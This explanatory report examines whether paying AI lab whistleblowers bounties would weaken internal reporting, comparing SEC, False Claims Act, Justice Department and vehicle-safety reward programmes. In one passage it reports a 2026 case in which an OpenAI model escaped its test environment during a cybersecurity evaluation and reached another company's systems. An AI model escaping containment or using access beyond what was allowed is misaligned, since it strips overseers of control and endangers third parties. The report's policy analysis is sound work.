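# Whether Paying Bounties for AI Safety Reports Weakens Internal Reporting and Attracts Poor Claims

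## What paying AI lab employees for risk reports would mean

A bounty, or award, is money that an authority pays to someone whose report of wrongdoing or danger leads to a defined result. It is usually a share of the sanction, meaning the fine or other money obtained through enforcement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, pays bounties for reports of securities violations under a programme that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Some researchers want something similar for frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the sanction, perhaps the 10 to 30 per cent that the SEC pays. Nobody has yet tried a bounty aimed at AI labs, so both sides of the argument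 rely heavily on evidence from other industries.

### A researcher's three choices

A researcher at a lab who discovers that colleagues skipped a safety test before releasing a model can report it internally, report it externally or say nothing. Internal reporting means telling a manager, compliance office, hotline or board, and external reporting means telling a regulator, law enforcement, a legislature or the public.

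Without a bounty, staying silent is usually the safest choice for a researcher. An internal report may lead the lab to run the test, at some risk to the researcher's standing. An external report puts the researcher's job at risk and earns nothing, even if it is sound. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblower cases from 1978 to 2020 and found that reporters suffered retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of them and career damage in 43 to 57 per cent. The ranges reflect cases where the facts are unclear. Reporters in famous cases may well be treated more harshly than those in ordinary ones, but there is little doubt that reporting tends to hurt the person who does it.

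A bounty changes the sum for an external report. Let *p* be the chance that the report ends in a sanction, *F* the size of that sanction, *s* the reporter's share, *q* the chance of retaliation and *L* what retaliation would cost. In money terms alone, reporting beats silence when

*p* × *s* × *F* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose the researcher earns $557,000 a year, which *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives as roughly the median for engineers at the lab Anthropic. If retaliation has a 60 per cent chance of happening and would cost two years' pay, the expected loss is about $670,000. A June 2026 draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Thirty days at that rate come to $30 million, so a 10 per cent award would be worth $3 million. The expected award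 would exceed the expected loss if the chance of a sanction were above 22 per cent. With a 30 per cent award, the break-even chance drops to about 7 per cent. The odds of retaliation, the two lost years and the thirty days are made up for illustration, and changing any of them could change the answer considerably.

An employee earns nothing directly from an internal report. If the manager listens, the lab runs the test and no regulator acts, there is no sanction to share. The worry that bounties draw reports away from employers stems from this, though programme rules can reduce the effect. The SEC's rules, for example, count an internal report in the reporter's favour.

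If AI lab employees can be paid for risk reports, those who stay silent give up a possible award. Waiting also becomes riskier, because bounty programmes generally pay for original information, meaning facts or analysis from the reporter's own knowledge that the authority did not already have, and a colleague may report first. But where the fine grows each day the violation continues, so does the award, and an employee could profit by delaying the report.

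### Two ways to pay, and some payments that are not bounties

Under an agency award, the reporter sends a tip, which is a single report that no one has yet judged on its merits. Agency staff decide whether to pursue it. If the case produces a sanction, the agency pays the reporter a share. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, both work this way.

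A qui tam suit, which a private person brings on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery, gives the reporter more power than a tip to an agency. An agency can quietly drop a weak tip, but a weak lawsuit can cost the defendant money until it is dismissed. The main American statute is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government. Beri and Baker give the reporter's share as 15 to 25 per cent; it rises to between 25 and 30 per cent if the government declines to join and the reporter wins alone. The Act would cover only some misconduct at an AI lab. A lab might be liable if it sold a model to a federal agency and certified a test it never ran, but probably not if it skipped the same test on a consumer product.

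Protection against retaliation differs from both. It forbids the employer to punish the reporter and provides a remedy if the employer does so anyway. That remedy can be generous, since some statutes double the back pay, but an employee whose report leads to a huge fine gets nothing if the employer doesn't retaliate. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) raise a remedy somewhat closer to a bounty. Under "accelerated vesting", an employee who suffers retaliation would receive at once equity due in later years. They compare its incentive effect to that of the SEC bounty, though it is still compensation for a loss.

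Bug bounties have little in common with these schemes except the name. A company or project invites outsiders to report flaws in its product and pays those who find them, so nobody is accusing an employer.

### Why the question arises at AI labs

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped build a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. According to figures Ganz and Koch cite from other industries, whistleblowers bring 40 per cent of fraud to light, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. These figures are at best a rough guide to AI, because fraud is more familiar than a dangerous capability in a new model.

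Anthropic engineers receive $557,000 a year, according to Ganz and Koch, and between 44 and 57 per cent of that, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, is equity. These figures are approximate because they rely on what employees disclose. Equity vests over years, meaning that employees earn the right to it in stages, and they can sell it only at certain times. Gitau and colleagues point out that someone at a frontier lab may therefore have several years' salary tied up in the company they are thinking of reporting.

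Daniel Kokotajlo left a research job at OpenAI in 2024. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, wrote that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up about 85 per cent of the family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story.

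The case shows how large the financial incentive to stay silent can be, but it gives little support to the usual kind of bounty. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn about where the technology was heading, and such a warning need not identify any offence. Without an offence there is no sanction, so a bounty of 30 per cent of the sanction would pay nothing.

Many of the dangers that worry lab employees may not be illegal. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold imagine a lab whose own evaluation finds that a new model, with a little coaxing, can plan devastating cyberattacks. The lab adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the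 test results in public and releases the model. Even then, they write, it is highly uncertain whether the lab has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues cite a real event from 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They doubt that current law would clearly have protected an employee who saw that risk beforehand and told the government.

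A percentage bounty therefore depends on legislators first creating duties backed by fines. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would partly do this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Skipping a test that the developer had promised in its framework could then be a violation. A government could instead pay fixed sums for reports of lawful dangers, but officials would have to decide how much to pay without a finding of wrongdoing to guide them.

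### The case for paying

Protection from retaliation applies after an employee has suffered a loss, and the employee has to connect that loss to the report. Employers can usually point to some other reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the cause was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can hardly tell who is right. An award depends on whether the report led to a sanction, not on why the employee was dismissed. It can also compensate for harms that reinstatement cannot fix, such as being unwelcome at other companies in what Beri and Baker call a "relatively tight-knit" industry.

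Rewards also seem to make people more likely to report, as Wallmeier found in a 2023 review of experiments cited by Beri and Baker. In Beri and Baker's own sample, financial motives appeared in 8 of the 30 cases, although only four reporters used a legal process that could have paid them. At least 26 of the 30 had some moral motive, so money doesn't seem to displace moral motives altogether. A 2010 study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had filed qui tam suits, and so stood to gain financially, found that their three leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism. People tend to describe themselves favorably, so this is weak evidence that money mattered little to them, but better evidence that people can have both kinds of motive.

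Beri and Baker's economic argument draws on work by the economist Givati, in which the best size of reward rises with how much the wrongdoer stands to gain and how much the reporter stands to lose. Both amounts are large at a frontier lab. Much of the bounty's effect may come from deterrence, because a manager has a strong reason not to skip a test if they know that any of forty colleagues could earn millions by disclosing it.

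Paying for reports would be justified if it brought in more accurate reports, or earlier ones, than whistleblower protection alone. Bullock and Arnold note that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, which shows that people use the programme but not how many of them would have come forward unpaid.

### Four objections, and what would test them

Critics expect bounties to have four side effects. Each is a claim about what payment would change, so the right comparison is with unpaid reporting as it works now, including its faults.

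**Employees will bypass internal channels.** If this objection is right, the share of reporters who go to their employer first should fall after a bounty begins, and company hotlines should receive fewer reports. If that share holds steady or rises, the objection is wrong. The share starts well below 100%, since half the people in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to an outside party, most of them with no prospect of an award.

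**Weak or self-interested reports will multiply.** This objection can be tested by measuring the share of tips that investigators can use, the staff time spent on the rest and the number of innocent firms that end up paying. A rise in total tips would not be enough to establish it, since good tips might rise as fast. Beri and Baker think the number of innocent firms that pay matters most for compliance, because a firm that expects fines whatever it does has less reason to obey the rules. The objection would be refuted if tips stayed as accurate as before and sorting them took a manageable amount of staff time. Self-interest alone would not confirm it, since at least a third of the reporters in Beri and Baker's sample of successful reports seem to have held a grudge. A subtler worry is that offering money for reporting weakens the moral motive to do it, an effect called crowding out. If this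 happens, conscientious people should report less once reporting is paid. Beri and Baker concede that the experiments on this conflict.

**Hazardous details will spread.** Hazardous details are technical information that could help someone cause serious harm, such as a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. An award for useful information gives reporters a reason to hand over more of it, and lawyers may see it before it reaches the agency. Leaks traced to paid reports would support this concern, as would evidence that paid reporters disclose more sensitive material than unpaid ones. A long record of paid programmes handling comparable secrets safely would count against it. This concern is the hardest of the four to check because an agency that leaks information has little incentive to disclose the leak.

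**Colleagues will trust each other less.** Safety research relies on people admitting what went wrong. If an awkward test result could be worth millions to whoever reports it, researchers may write less down or restrict who can see their results. If this objection is right, then after a bounty is introduced, the teams it covers should log fewer incidents and be less candid than similar teams outside the scheme. Social pressure is already a problem, having weighed against reporting in at least 47 per cent of Beri and Baker's cases.

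### What AI whistleblower law offers now

Current AI whistleblower measures protect reporters but do not pay them. California's SB 53, which is in force, shields employees who disclose catastrophic risks but offers no award. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover internal and external reports, including reports of some dangers that break no law. It would provide reinstatement, double back pay and damages, but only for retaliation. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act offers much the same remedies to employees who report violations of federal AI law. In September 2026 Sanders and Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders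 and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Their summary of the bill mentions no payment to reporters, and prison terms would not raise money to fund one.

Some lab employees can already seek a bounty through the general financial programmes. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* explains that AI employees can report to the SEC or CFTC anonymously through a lawyer, though they must eventually identify themselves to collect an award. It adds that a non-disclosure agreement cannot lawfully stop them from reporting possible violations to the SEC. The guide comes from a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in their coming forward. A researcher whose lab lied to its investors about the skipped test might have a claim today, but would have none if the lab skipped the test without breaking the law.

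## The SEC programme and whether rewards draw reports away from employers

A researcher who reports that a lab lied to its investors would claim an award under the SEC programme created by section 922 of the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2010, before the programme opened, business groups warned that its awards would lead employees to bypass their employers. The programme's rules and record are the natural place to look for evidence of whether they were right.

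Section 922, which became law on 21 July 2010, obliges the SEC to pay people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. The reporters in a case share between 10 and 30 per cent of what the SEC collects, which can be much less than what it is owed. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), one whistleblower won an award that year but received no payment because the agency had not yet collected anything. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year. Before 2010, it could pay only for tips about insider trading, and at most 10 per cent, as the defence lawyer Steven Pearlman explained at a symposium held by the research organisation RAND in May 2011.

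One award went to a Brazilian former surgeon who had reported kickbacks at the medical-device maker Zimmer Biomet. The company paid a $30 million penalty in 2017 and the surgeon received $4.5 million, or 15 per cent of it, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The surgeon had reportedly told the company about the kickbacks before going to the SEC, though the programme did not require it.

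### The dispute over reporting internally first

The SEC published draft rules in November 2010 and asked whether employees should have to report internally before they could claim an award. It received more than 240 comment letters and about 1,300 form letters, and commenters disagreed sharply on this question.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2010), a business federation, made the fullest case for such a condition. A company that hears about a problem early can stop it sooner than a busy regulator can. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed companies have had to give employees a confidential and anonymous way to raise accounting complaints with the board's audit committee. The Chamber feared that awards would draw reports away from these channels. The smallest possible award, $100,000, was about twice the median annual US household income, and few employees would give up the chance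 of one out of loyalty. The National Association of Corporate Directors expressed the same fear on behalf of more than 10,000 members in *Sustained Ethical Corporate Culture at Risk From Proposed SEC Whistleblower Rules* (2010).

To show that internal channels worked, the Chamber cited a hotline operator's survey of about 117,000 reports from 2009. Companies investigated 73 per cent of them, and 40 per cent of the investigations led the company to act. The Justice Department, by comparison, had chosen to pursue only about 26 per cent of qui tam suits. This comparison is weak because, by the Chamber's own account, roughly half of internal reports concern personnel matters, and disciplining an employee takes far less than joining a federal fraud case. The Chamber also cited a study in which companies' shares fell by almost 3 per cent, relative to the market, in the five days around a public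 allegation. It inferred that even unfounded allegations hurt shareholders, but an average across all allegations can't show that, since some of the companies had presumably done wrong.

The Chamber proposed that the SEC pay only people who had first reported internally and given the company a reasonable time to respond, perhaps 90 days. It would have exempted employees who could show the SEC that their company's reporting system was inadequate.

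A second letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2011) added that a whistleblower would benefit from "letting the problem grow", because a larger fraud brings a larger sanction. The National Whistleblowers Center (2011), an advocacy group, replied that it knew of no published court decision supporting this claim. The SEC's later record suggests that delay is a real problem, since the agency reduced eight awards in fiscal 2025 because whistleblowers had waited unreasonably long to report. Its annual report doesn't give the reasons for these delays, and people delay out of fear or doubt as well as greed.

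Opponents of requiring employees to report internally first thought it would silence people. An employee who feared retaliation might risk a confidential report to the SEC but not a report to the boss. Employees often have little anonymity inside a company, because only a few people may know the facts. Senator Chuck Grassley told the SEC that the requirement would be "at odds with the law Congress wrote". Stephen Kohn, the National Whistleblowers Center's executive director, gave the concern about silence some support at the RAND symposium, where he presented survey data showing that about 40 per cent of employees who saw misconduct told nobody.

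Kohn's group, the National Whistleblowers Center, also accused business of inconsistency. Its report *Impact of Qui Tam Laws on Internal Compliance* (2010) describes *Brown & Root v. Donovan*, a 1984 case in which a company fired a quality inspector who had complained internally. The company persuaded a federal appeals court that the inspector had no protection because the complaint had never gone to the government. According to the report, corporate lawyers had told courts for some 25 years that internal reporters were not whistleblowers, and now they wanted employees to report internally first. This history explains why whistleblowers' lawyers had little faith in an internal-first rule, though it doesn't prove that such a rule would fail.

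Much of the disagreement was about how well internal channels already worked. At the RAND symposium, critics of the awards tended to think these channels were adequate, while supporters thought too many existed in name only. The two sides also disagreed about the law's purpose. In a formal comment, the National Whistleblowers Center argued that Congress passed the Act to detect and prosecute fraud, not to encourage compliance programmes. On that view, nothing is lost when an employee reports to the SEC instead of an internal hotline, as long as the SEC handles the report well.

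### How the SEC tried to keep internal reporting worthwhile

The SEC (2011) refused to make internal reporting a condition. Its main reason was that a significant number of people would report to the agency for the money, but would tell nobody if they had to tell their employer first. It also wanted to learn of some frauds before the company could destroy documents or lean on witnesses. Finally, it expected a voluntary system to improve companies' own channels, since employees would use only those they trusted. (The federal vehicle safety programme later took the other course and made internal reporting the general rule.)

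The SEC gave employees an incentive to report internally. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the report as if it had received it on the date of the internal report. The draft rules had allowed 90 days. Some commenters wanted 180 or more, but the SEC chose a shorter period because it wanted information quickly.

If the company investigates and gives its findings to the SEC, the agency also credits the employee with everything the company discloses, even if the original complaint was too vague to have started an SEC case by itself.

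The SEC can then raise the percentage for using the internal system or lower it for interfering with that system, and it decides by how much case by case. Since December 2020, it has presumed that a reporter will get the full 30 per cent where it expects the maximum award to be $5 million or less and nothing counts against the reporter. In those cases, an internal report can add little to the percentage.

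Suppose that on 2 March 2026 a researcher tells her lab's compliance office that the company misled investors about a safety test. Her 120-day window for filing with the SEC closes on 30 June. On 10 April a colleague who knows nothing of her complaint tips off the SEC, and the agency opens an investigation. On 20 May the lab gives the SEC the results of its own inquiry, which include two misstatements the researcher had not known about. She files with the SEC on 26 June.

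The SEC dates her report to 2 March, ahead of the colleague's, if it was specific and credible enough to have started an investigation. She also gets credit for the two extra misstatements. If the SEC collects $20 million for the first misstatement and $10 million for the others, the award is a share of $30 million and would be worth between $3 million and $9 million, instead of between $2 million and $6 million. The colleague may still receive part of it if his tip contributed significantly to the case. If she had filed on 8 July instead, she would have lost her place ahead of him and faced a harder test, because someone who reports on a matter already under investigation has to show that they contributed significantly to the result.

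In the earlier calculation, an internal report can raise both *s*, the reporter's share, and *F*, the sanction. But it can also lower *p*, the chance of any sanction, because a company that learns of a problem early may fix it or win leniency. The Chamber argued in its second letter that lawyers might advise clients to discount the credit for internal reporting, since an early warning lets the company shrink the penalty. The SEC's rules help people who report internally most when the company would be penalised anyway, and not at all when it fixes the problem and avoids a penalty.

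The SEC also limited awards to people whose work gives them access to other employees' complaints. It did not want a compliance officer to hear an allegation on Monday and sell it to the government on Tuesday, which it called "front running". The limits cover:

- officers and directors who learn of misconduct from someone else's report or through the company's compliance process;
- employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit;
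- outside firms that investigate possible violations for the company;
- accountants who find violations by a client during work that securities law requires.

Ordinary supervisors can claim rewards because the SEC thought they were too likely to know about misconduct to be excluded. An officer who discovers a fraud by other senior managers can also claim.

The exceptions are fairly wide. Someone in a restricted role can still claim an award if they reasonably believe that a report is needed to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also claim once 120 days have passed since they told the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer or their own supervisor. Holding a complaint for 120 days without telling any of these people doesn't qualify, but if the restricted person learned of the problem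 from a report that these people already had, the period runs from the day the restricted person learned of it.

An AI programme would have to decide who belongs in these categories. Like auditors, a lab's safety evaluators look for problems for a living, and paying them for what they find might tempt them to take it straight to the government. But they are also the most likely to know that a test went badly. Under the SEC's version, with its 120-day exception, they could still claim a reward after a delay.

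### Why protection can push reports outward

An employee may go to the SEC for legal protection as well as money. Section 922 forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and entitles those who suffer it to double back pay. When the final rules came out in 2011, the law firm Cooley warned in *Final Whistleblower Rules* that someone who reported only internally would presumably lack this protection, which could encourage reports to the SEC.

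The Supreme Court confirmed that reading in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* in 2018. Somers had complained to the company's senior management but not to the SEC, and then lost his job. As Thomas explains in *A Decade with Dodd-Frank*, the ruling means that Dodd-Frank protects employees only after they have reported to the SEC. In 2020 the agency also required the report to be in writing, according to Proskauer's *SEC Amends Whistleblower Program Rules*.

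People who report only internally may still have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, but courts have interpreted that law narrowly. Pearlman described the case of Harkness, a general counsel who complained that her company's president had improperly disclosed information to an outside investor. She lost because she had not checked whether the rule she relied on applied to a company that was not yet publicly traded, which the court expected of a lawyer with her experience. A court might give an engineer more leeway, but the engineer could not be sure of that.

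The award rules therefore allow a delay that the protection rules make risky. The researcher who complains on 2 March can wait until 30 June to write to the SEC and still be treated as having reported on 2 March. But if the lab dismisses her on 9 March and she has not yet written to the SEC, she has no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank. A cautious lawyer would tell her to report to the lab and the SEC on the same day. The SEC would give her the same credit for this as for reporting internally first. The employer would still hear about the problem, but would lose the chance to deal with it before the government knows.

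This effect would exist even if the SEC paid no awards. Any shift towards external reporting after 2018 could therefore come from the ruling as easily as from the money. Legislators could remove the effect without changing bounties by giving internal reports the same protection as external ones, as the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would.

### How many reporters went to their employer first

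Defenders of bounties most often quote a figure from the National Whistleblowers Center's 2010 report, which the Center wrote to influence the SEC's rules. Staff searched a legal database for federal district court decisions since January 2007 that involved the False Claims Act's ban on retaliation. They found 128 cases and set aside 21, mostly because they could not tell how the employee had reported. Of the remaining 107 employees, 96 (89.7 per cent) had first gone to a supervisor or compliance department, and 11 (10.3 per cent) had gone straight to the government. Five of the 107 worked in compliance, and only one of them had bypassed the company. The Center concluded that rewards have "no negative impact whatsoever" on internal reporting.

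The Chamber called the analysis circular because every case in the sample involved alleged retaliation, and in its view a retaliation claim practically presupposed an internal report. The National Whistleblowers Center replied that the sample probably understated internal reporting, because nearly every court had held that a purely internal complaint did not qualify for protection. Three months earlier, the Center had reported that the courts were evenly split on the question.

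The group seems right that the law did not require an internal report, but the sample is still biased. Employers usually retaliate against people they know have complained. A person files a qui tam suit in secret, and the company may not learn who filed it until the government has decided whether to join the case. Employees who go quietly to the government are therefore less likely to suffer retaliation early on, and less likely to appear in a collection of retaliation cases.

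A smaller study partly avoids this problem. In a 2010 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello reported interviews with whistleblowers from successful cases against drug companies. They found that 18 of 22 insiders (82 per cent) had first tried to fix matters internally. The National Whistleblowers Center's report treats the other four as outsiders with no internal channel, and concludes that everyone who could report internally did so. But the Center's letter of March 2011 quotes the journal article, which describes all 22 as insiders. If that description is right, four insiders bypassed their employers.

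Even a perfect count of False Claims Act reporters couldn't show what they would have done without the prospect of a reward, because all of them could hope for one. Half of Beri and Baker's mostly unrewarded whistleblowers went outside first, compared with the 10.3 per cent. The difference more likely arises because such cases become famous when someone goes outside than because rewards make people more loyal to internal channels.

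Kohn argued that the result applied to the SEC anyway, Orr reports in *Whistleblower Group Issues Report Saying Cash Incentive Doesn't Drive Informants To Authorities*. The False Claims Act had no minimum penalty, paid an average of $1.7 million and let people sue even if the government declined to. If such a strong inducement did not draw employees away from internal channels, he reasoned, the SEC's weaker one should not either. Kohn added that employees can't predict the size of an award when they decide where to report. This is plausible for exact sums but less convincing for the general prospect of becoming rich, which people can understand without predicting an amount and which is presumably why supporters expect bounties to work.

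According to Thomas, a former SEC enforcement official who now represents whistleblowers, the SEC gave a similar figure in 2019, when it said that 85 per cent of awards had gone to people who first reported internally. The agency did not give this share in its report for fiscal 2025, but it did say that it had reduced no award that year for interference with an internal reporting system.

The 85 per cent figure describes only award winners, who may differ a great deal from other employees who send tips. In an invented example, 400 employees send tips to the SEC, and only 100 of them told their employer first. Of those 100, 17 win awards because the employer's investigation strengthened their cases, while only three of the other 300 do. Eighty-five per cent of the winners reported internally first, though 75 per cent of all the employees who sent tips did not. The SEC's rules do give internal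 reporters an extra route to an award, so some difference in success rates is likely. The SEC's figure also leaves out employees who complained internally, saw the problem fixed and never needed the SEC.

Surveys cover employees in general, not only award winners. According to Ethics Resource Center figures cited by the Chamber, 58 per cent of employees who saw misconduct in 2007 reported it, and 63 per cent did so in 2009, almost always internally. Thomas gives 69 per cent for 2018, from a survey by the Ethics and Compliance Initiative. That rise is hard to reconcile with a collapse in internal reporting after 2010, unless a great many reports had moved outside. But the increase began before the awards existed. The surveys also cover every kind of misconduct, most of which could never earn an SEC award, so a large fall in internal reports of securities fraud could go unnoticed in the average.

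A better test would count internal reports of securities violations at the same companies before and after the programme began, and compare them with internal reports of misconduct that no bounty covers. The figures from the National Whistleblowers Center and the SEC show that most award winners had told their employers first. This makes untenable the Chamber's extreme prediction, which was that it was "difficult to imagine" many employees forgoing a life-changing award by reporting internally. It is still unclear how many other employees the money drew away from internal reporting.

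### Whether fraud fell

In a 2022 study, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee examined whether section 922 reduced accounting fraud. According to Chicago Booth, where Berger teaches, they used the F-score because much fraud goes undetected. The F-score estimates from a company's accounts how likely they are to contain a material misstatement. It draws on the quality of the company's accruals (income and costs recorded before any cash changes hands), its performance and its need for outside finance.

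Before Dodd-Frank, seventeen states already had false claims laws that could reward people for reporting securities fraud at companies in which the state's pension funds held shares. Berger and Lee expected the new law to affect these companies less than others, for which the threat of paid whistleblowers was new. They examined more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. F-scores fell by 12 per cent between 2008 and 2010 at companies exposed to the state laws, and by up to 22 per cent after Dodd-Frank at those newly exposed to whistleblower rewards. Audit fees did not change significantly.

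This is better evidence than the counts of successful whistleblowers, because it compares companies with different exposure and doesn't depend on who won an award. It also comes from academic researchers who are not party to the dispute over the awards. It suggests that any harm section 922 did to internal reporting was too small to cancel out the deterrent effect. But the F-score is an estimate, and managers might have cleaned up their accounts while their employees stopped using the hotline. There is also no obvious equivalent for AI labs. Outsiders can estimate the risk of fraud across thousands of companies because financial accounts follow a common format, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they don't report safety problems in a common format.

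### The Justice Department's pilot

The Justice Department has since tried to give both employers and employees a reason to use internal channels. Its Criminal Division launched the Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program on 1 August 2024. A reporter can receive up to 30 per cent of the first $100 million in net forfeited proceeds and up to 5 per cent of the next $400 million, according to Carlton Fields' *DOJ Launches Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*. The maximum award is therefore $50 million. The department decides how much to pay and, unlike the SEC, guarantees no minimum.

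Employees again have 120 days after an internal report to go to the government. The department treats the date of the internal report as the date of disclosure (Ballard Spahr, 2026). The company now has a matching period: if it reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint, it can keep the presumption that prosecutors will decline to charge it, as long as it gives up its gains and meets the department's other conditions. This holds even if the whistleblower reached the department first, which would previously have disqualified the company (Covington, 2024).

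Under this arrangement a company has much to gain from receiving complaints, because the 120 days begin only when someone complains internally. It also has reason to hurry, because the Department of Justice now requires companies to come forward before the department contacts them, and a whistleblower's tip could prompt that contact at any time.

A revision to the pilot in May 2025 added subjects, and another on 30 July 2026 relaxed a rule that had excluded people who might claim under other programmes, according to Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program's Bar on "Other Program" Claimants*. The pilot's three-year term runs until at least 1 August 2027. Mondaq's *DOJ Announces First Ever Antitrust Whistleblower Award* concerns a separate reward programme in the department's Antitrust Division, so that award is not evidence about the pilot. As of 31 July 2026, two years after the launch,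 the pilot's web page still listed its award claim forms as "available soon". It is too early to know whether the matching deadlines bring more complaints to employers.

Anyone copying the 120-day period for AI would need to consider whether it is too long. Securities fraud usually does financial harm, which a later penalty can partly repair. A lab that skipped a safety test could release the model well within four months, and a warning to the government after the release would be much less useful.

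## The vehicle safety programme, which requires employees to report internally first

The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act, which became law on 4 December 2015, lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, pay industry insiders who report dangerous defects. According to the National Whistleblower Center (2023), its main sponsor, Senator John Thune, described it as modelled on existing laws such as the one that rewards people who report tax violations. But Congress also adopted a condition that the SEC had rejected, under which an employee who bypasses the employer's reporting system can lose the whole award. The Act is the closest existing model for a bounty at AI labs, because many of the potential reporters are engineers and the danger is physical.

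### Who can claim

The U.S. Code's *Whistleblower incentives and protections* opens the programme to any employee or contractor of a vehicle manufacturer, parts supplier or dealership. They can report a defect, a failure to meet a safety standard or a breach of the duty to notify the regulator, if the problem is likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. As at the SEC, the sanctions must exceed $1 million, and the award is between 10 and 30 per cent of what the government collects. Unlike the SEC, NHTSA can choose to pay nothing even if the reporter meets every condition. Whistleblowers' lawyers asked it to give up this discretion, and it refused.

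NHTSA's final rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), took effect on 16 January 2025. Former employees and staff of foreign parent companies qualify. Officers, compliance staff and internal auditors can claim on the same terms as everyone else. The National Whistleblower Center, which usually argues for wider eligibility, had asked NHTSA to exclude people who learn of a problem through the company's own compliance process. NHTSA replied that such people might have information it lacked. A lab's safety evaluators would therefore find it easier to claim under the vehicle rules than under the SEC's.

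### The condition and its exceptions

The condition applies only if the company has an internal reporting mechanism that protects employees from retaliation. If it does, an employee who wants an award must report the information through that mechanism, or at least try to, unless one of these exceptions applies:

- the employee reasonably believed that an internal report would lead to retaliation, even though retaliation is illegal;
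- the employee reasonably believed that someone had already reported the information internally;
- the employee reasonably believed that the company was already looking into it;
- the employee reasonably believed that the company already knew about it in some other way;
- NHTSA has good cause to waive the condition.

The statute sets no interval between the internal report and the report to NHTSA, and doesn't specify which must come first. Hyundai asked for a waiting period, so that employees could not tell the company and the regulator in quick succession. An association of parts suppliers wanted the manufacturer to hear first in every case. NHTSA rejected both ideas, reasoning that a company can fix a defect just as quickly if the regulator also knows about it. An employee could apparently ring the company hotline in the morning and write to NHTSA in the afternoon. The employer would get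 a warning, but not the head start that the Chamber of Commerce had sought with its proposed 90-day period at the SEC.

Ford wanted employees to put internal reports in writing, but NHTSA said a call to a company hotline would generally be enough. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto asked for blanket exemptions, including one for employees in countries that do not protect internal whistleblowers. NHTSA refused and said it would judge each case on its facts. This approach is flexible, but an employee has to decide whether to report internally years before finding out whether an exception applied.

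Two other parts of vehicle safety law make the condition less harsh. The ban on retaliation covers employees who give information to their employer as well as those who go to the regulator, so employees who report internally are protected, whereas under Dodd-Frank they may not be. A manufacturer must also notify NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Hyundai. An internal report can therefore trigger that deadline. If an AI law copied the condition without a similar deadline, a warning could stay indefinitely with the manager who had skipped the test.

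### The Hyundai and Kia engines

NHTSA made its first award to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had worked at Hyundai in South Korea for more than 25 years, according to the National Law Review. NHTSA keeps whistleblowers' names confidential, but Insurance Journal (2021) named Kim in its report on the award.

The case concerned Hyundai's Theta II engine. Hyundai told NHTSA that metal debris left over from manufacturing could restrict oil flow to the bearings, which could then wear out and cause the car to stall while moving. In the worst cases, broken parts punctured the engine block and the leaking oil caught fire. NHTSA raised the problem with Hyundai in June 2015, and that September the company recalled some Sonatas from the 2011 and 2012 model years. The regulator knew about the engine before it met Kim, but it lacked evidence of how much the companies had known, and when.

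Kim supplied some of that evidence, including information from the Quality Strategy Team at Hyundai's Korean parent company. NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination* found that Kim had raised concerns with others at the company, who rebuffed him. It does not identify them or give the date he raised his concerns. According to Posky's *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million* (2021), Kim first came to NHTSA's office in August 2016 with an internal report from the quality team.

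On 31 March 2017 Hyundai recalled Sonatas and Santa Fe Sports from the 2013 and 2014 model years. NHTSA opened investigations into Hyundai and Kia on 18 May, and both companies settled on 23 November 2020. NHTSA had concluded that they were too slow to recall more than 1.6 million vehicles and had given it inaccurate information about the defects, which Hyundai disputed. The penalties totalled $210 million, of which the companies had to pay well under half in cash.

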